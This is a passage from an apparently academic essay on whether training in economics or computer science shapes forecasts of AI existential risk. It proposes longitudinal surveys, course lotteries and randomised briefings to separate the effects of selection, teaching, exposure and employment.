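The method may underestimate the role of values, because people often leave them unstated. The language models had to infer 42.5% of the value judgements, compared with about 5% of the forecasts. Podcast guests are also not a representative sample of any profession.

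Koçak and colleagues make no claim about why the guests hold their beliefs. LeCun and Yampolskiy are both computer scientists, so the subject they trained in can't explain why they disagree, although their particular education might. The analysis suggests that differences in values are not the main source of disagreement about existential risk, which is consistent with the results of the structured debate. If so, any effect of training on these estimates would come mostly through beliefs about how AI will develop and what it will cause.

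### How to measure the effect of training

A study that followed students from before their degrees until after they started work could separate the four causes much better. Researchers would ask new economics and computer science students for their forecasts before the first lecture, then repeat the questions every year. They would ask about output, jobs and catastrophe separately, and record which arguments about AI the students had already encountered.

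Suppose new economics students put the risk of catastrophe at 5% on average and new computer science students put it at 6%. By graduation, the figures are 5% and 9%. The initial gap of one percentage point can't come from the degrees, so it reflects selection or earlier experience. The other three points of the final gap appeared while the students were at university. News about AI would have reached both groups, so it would explain little of that increase unless they reacted to it differently.

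Those three points could still come from friends, internships or student societies. To isolate the effect of teaching, researchers could study oversubscribed courses that allocate places by lottery. Applicants who did and didn't get a place would then differ only by chance at the start. The researchers would also have to keep surveying people who changed subject or dropped out, because if students who disagreed with what they were taught left, the average view among those remaining could shift without anyone changing their mind.

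Randomised briefings would test the effect of exposure. Some students in each discipline would read about bottlenecks and the slow spread of earlier technologies, others about recent progress in AI and instrumental convergence, and others about something unrelated. If exposure caused the gap, economics students who read about AI should move towards the computer scientists' estimates, and computer science students who read about bottlenecks should move towards the economists'. Each group would need about 175 people to give an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.3 standard deviations. Researchers should repeat the questions several months later, because an immediate change may not last.

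Researchers could measure the effect of employment by recording each person's estimate before they apply for jobs and again a year or two after they start. If working at an AI company changes people's minds, new employees' estimates should move after they join. If the companies attract people who already hold those views, the difference should appear in the estimates recorded before they applied.

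Such a study would take years, and AI could change so much that the original questions no longer made sense. A shorter version could copy the one-term survey by Frank and colleagues, but ask students about AI in the first and last weeks of a macroeconomics course, a machine learning course and an astronomy course. It would measure only the effect of a single term on undergraduates, but it would directly test whether learning economics changes what people expect from AI, which none of the studies of generosity or cooperation did.
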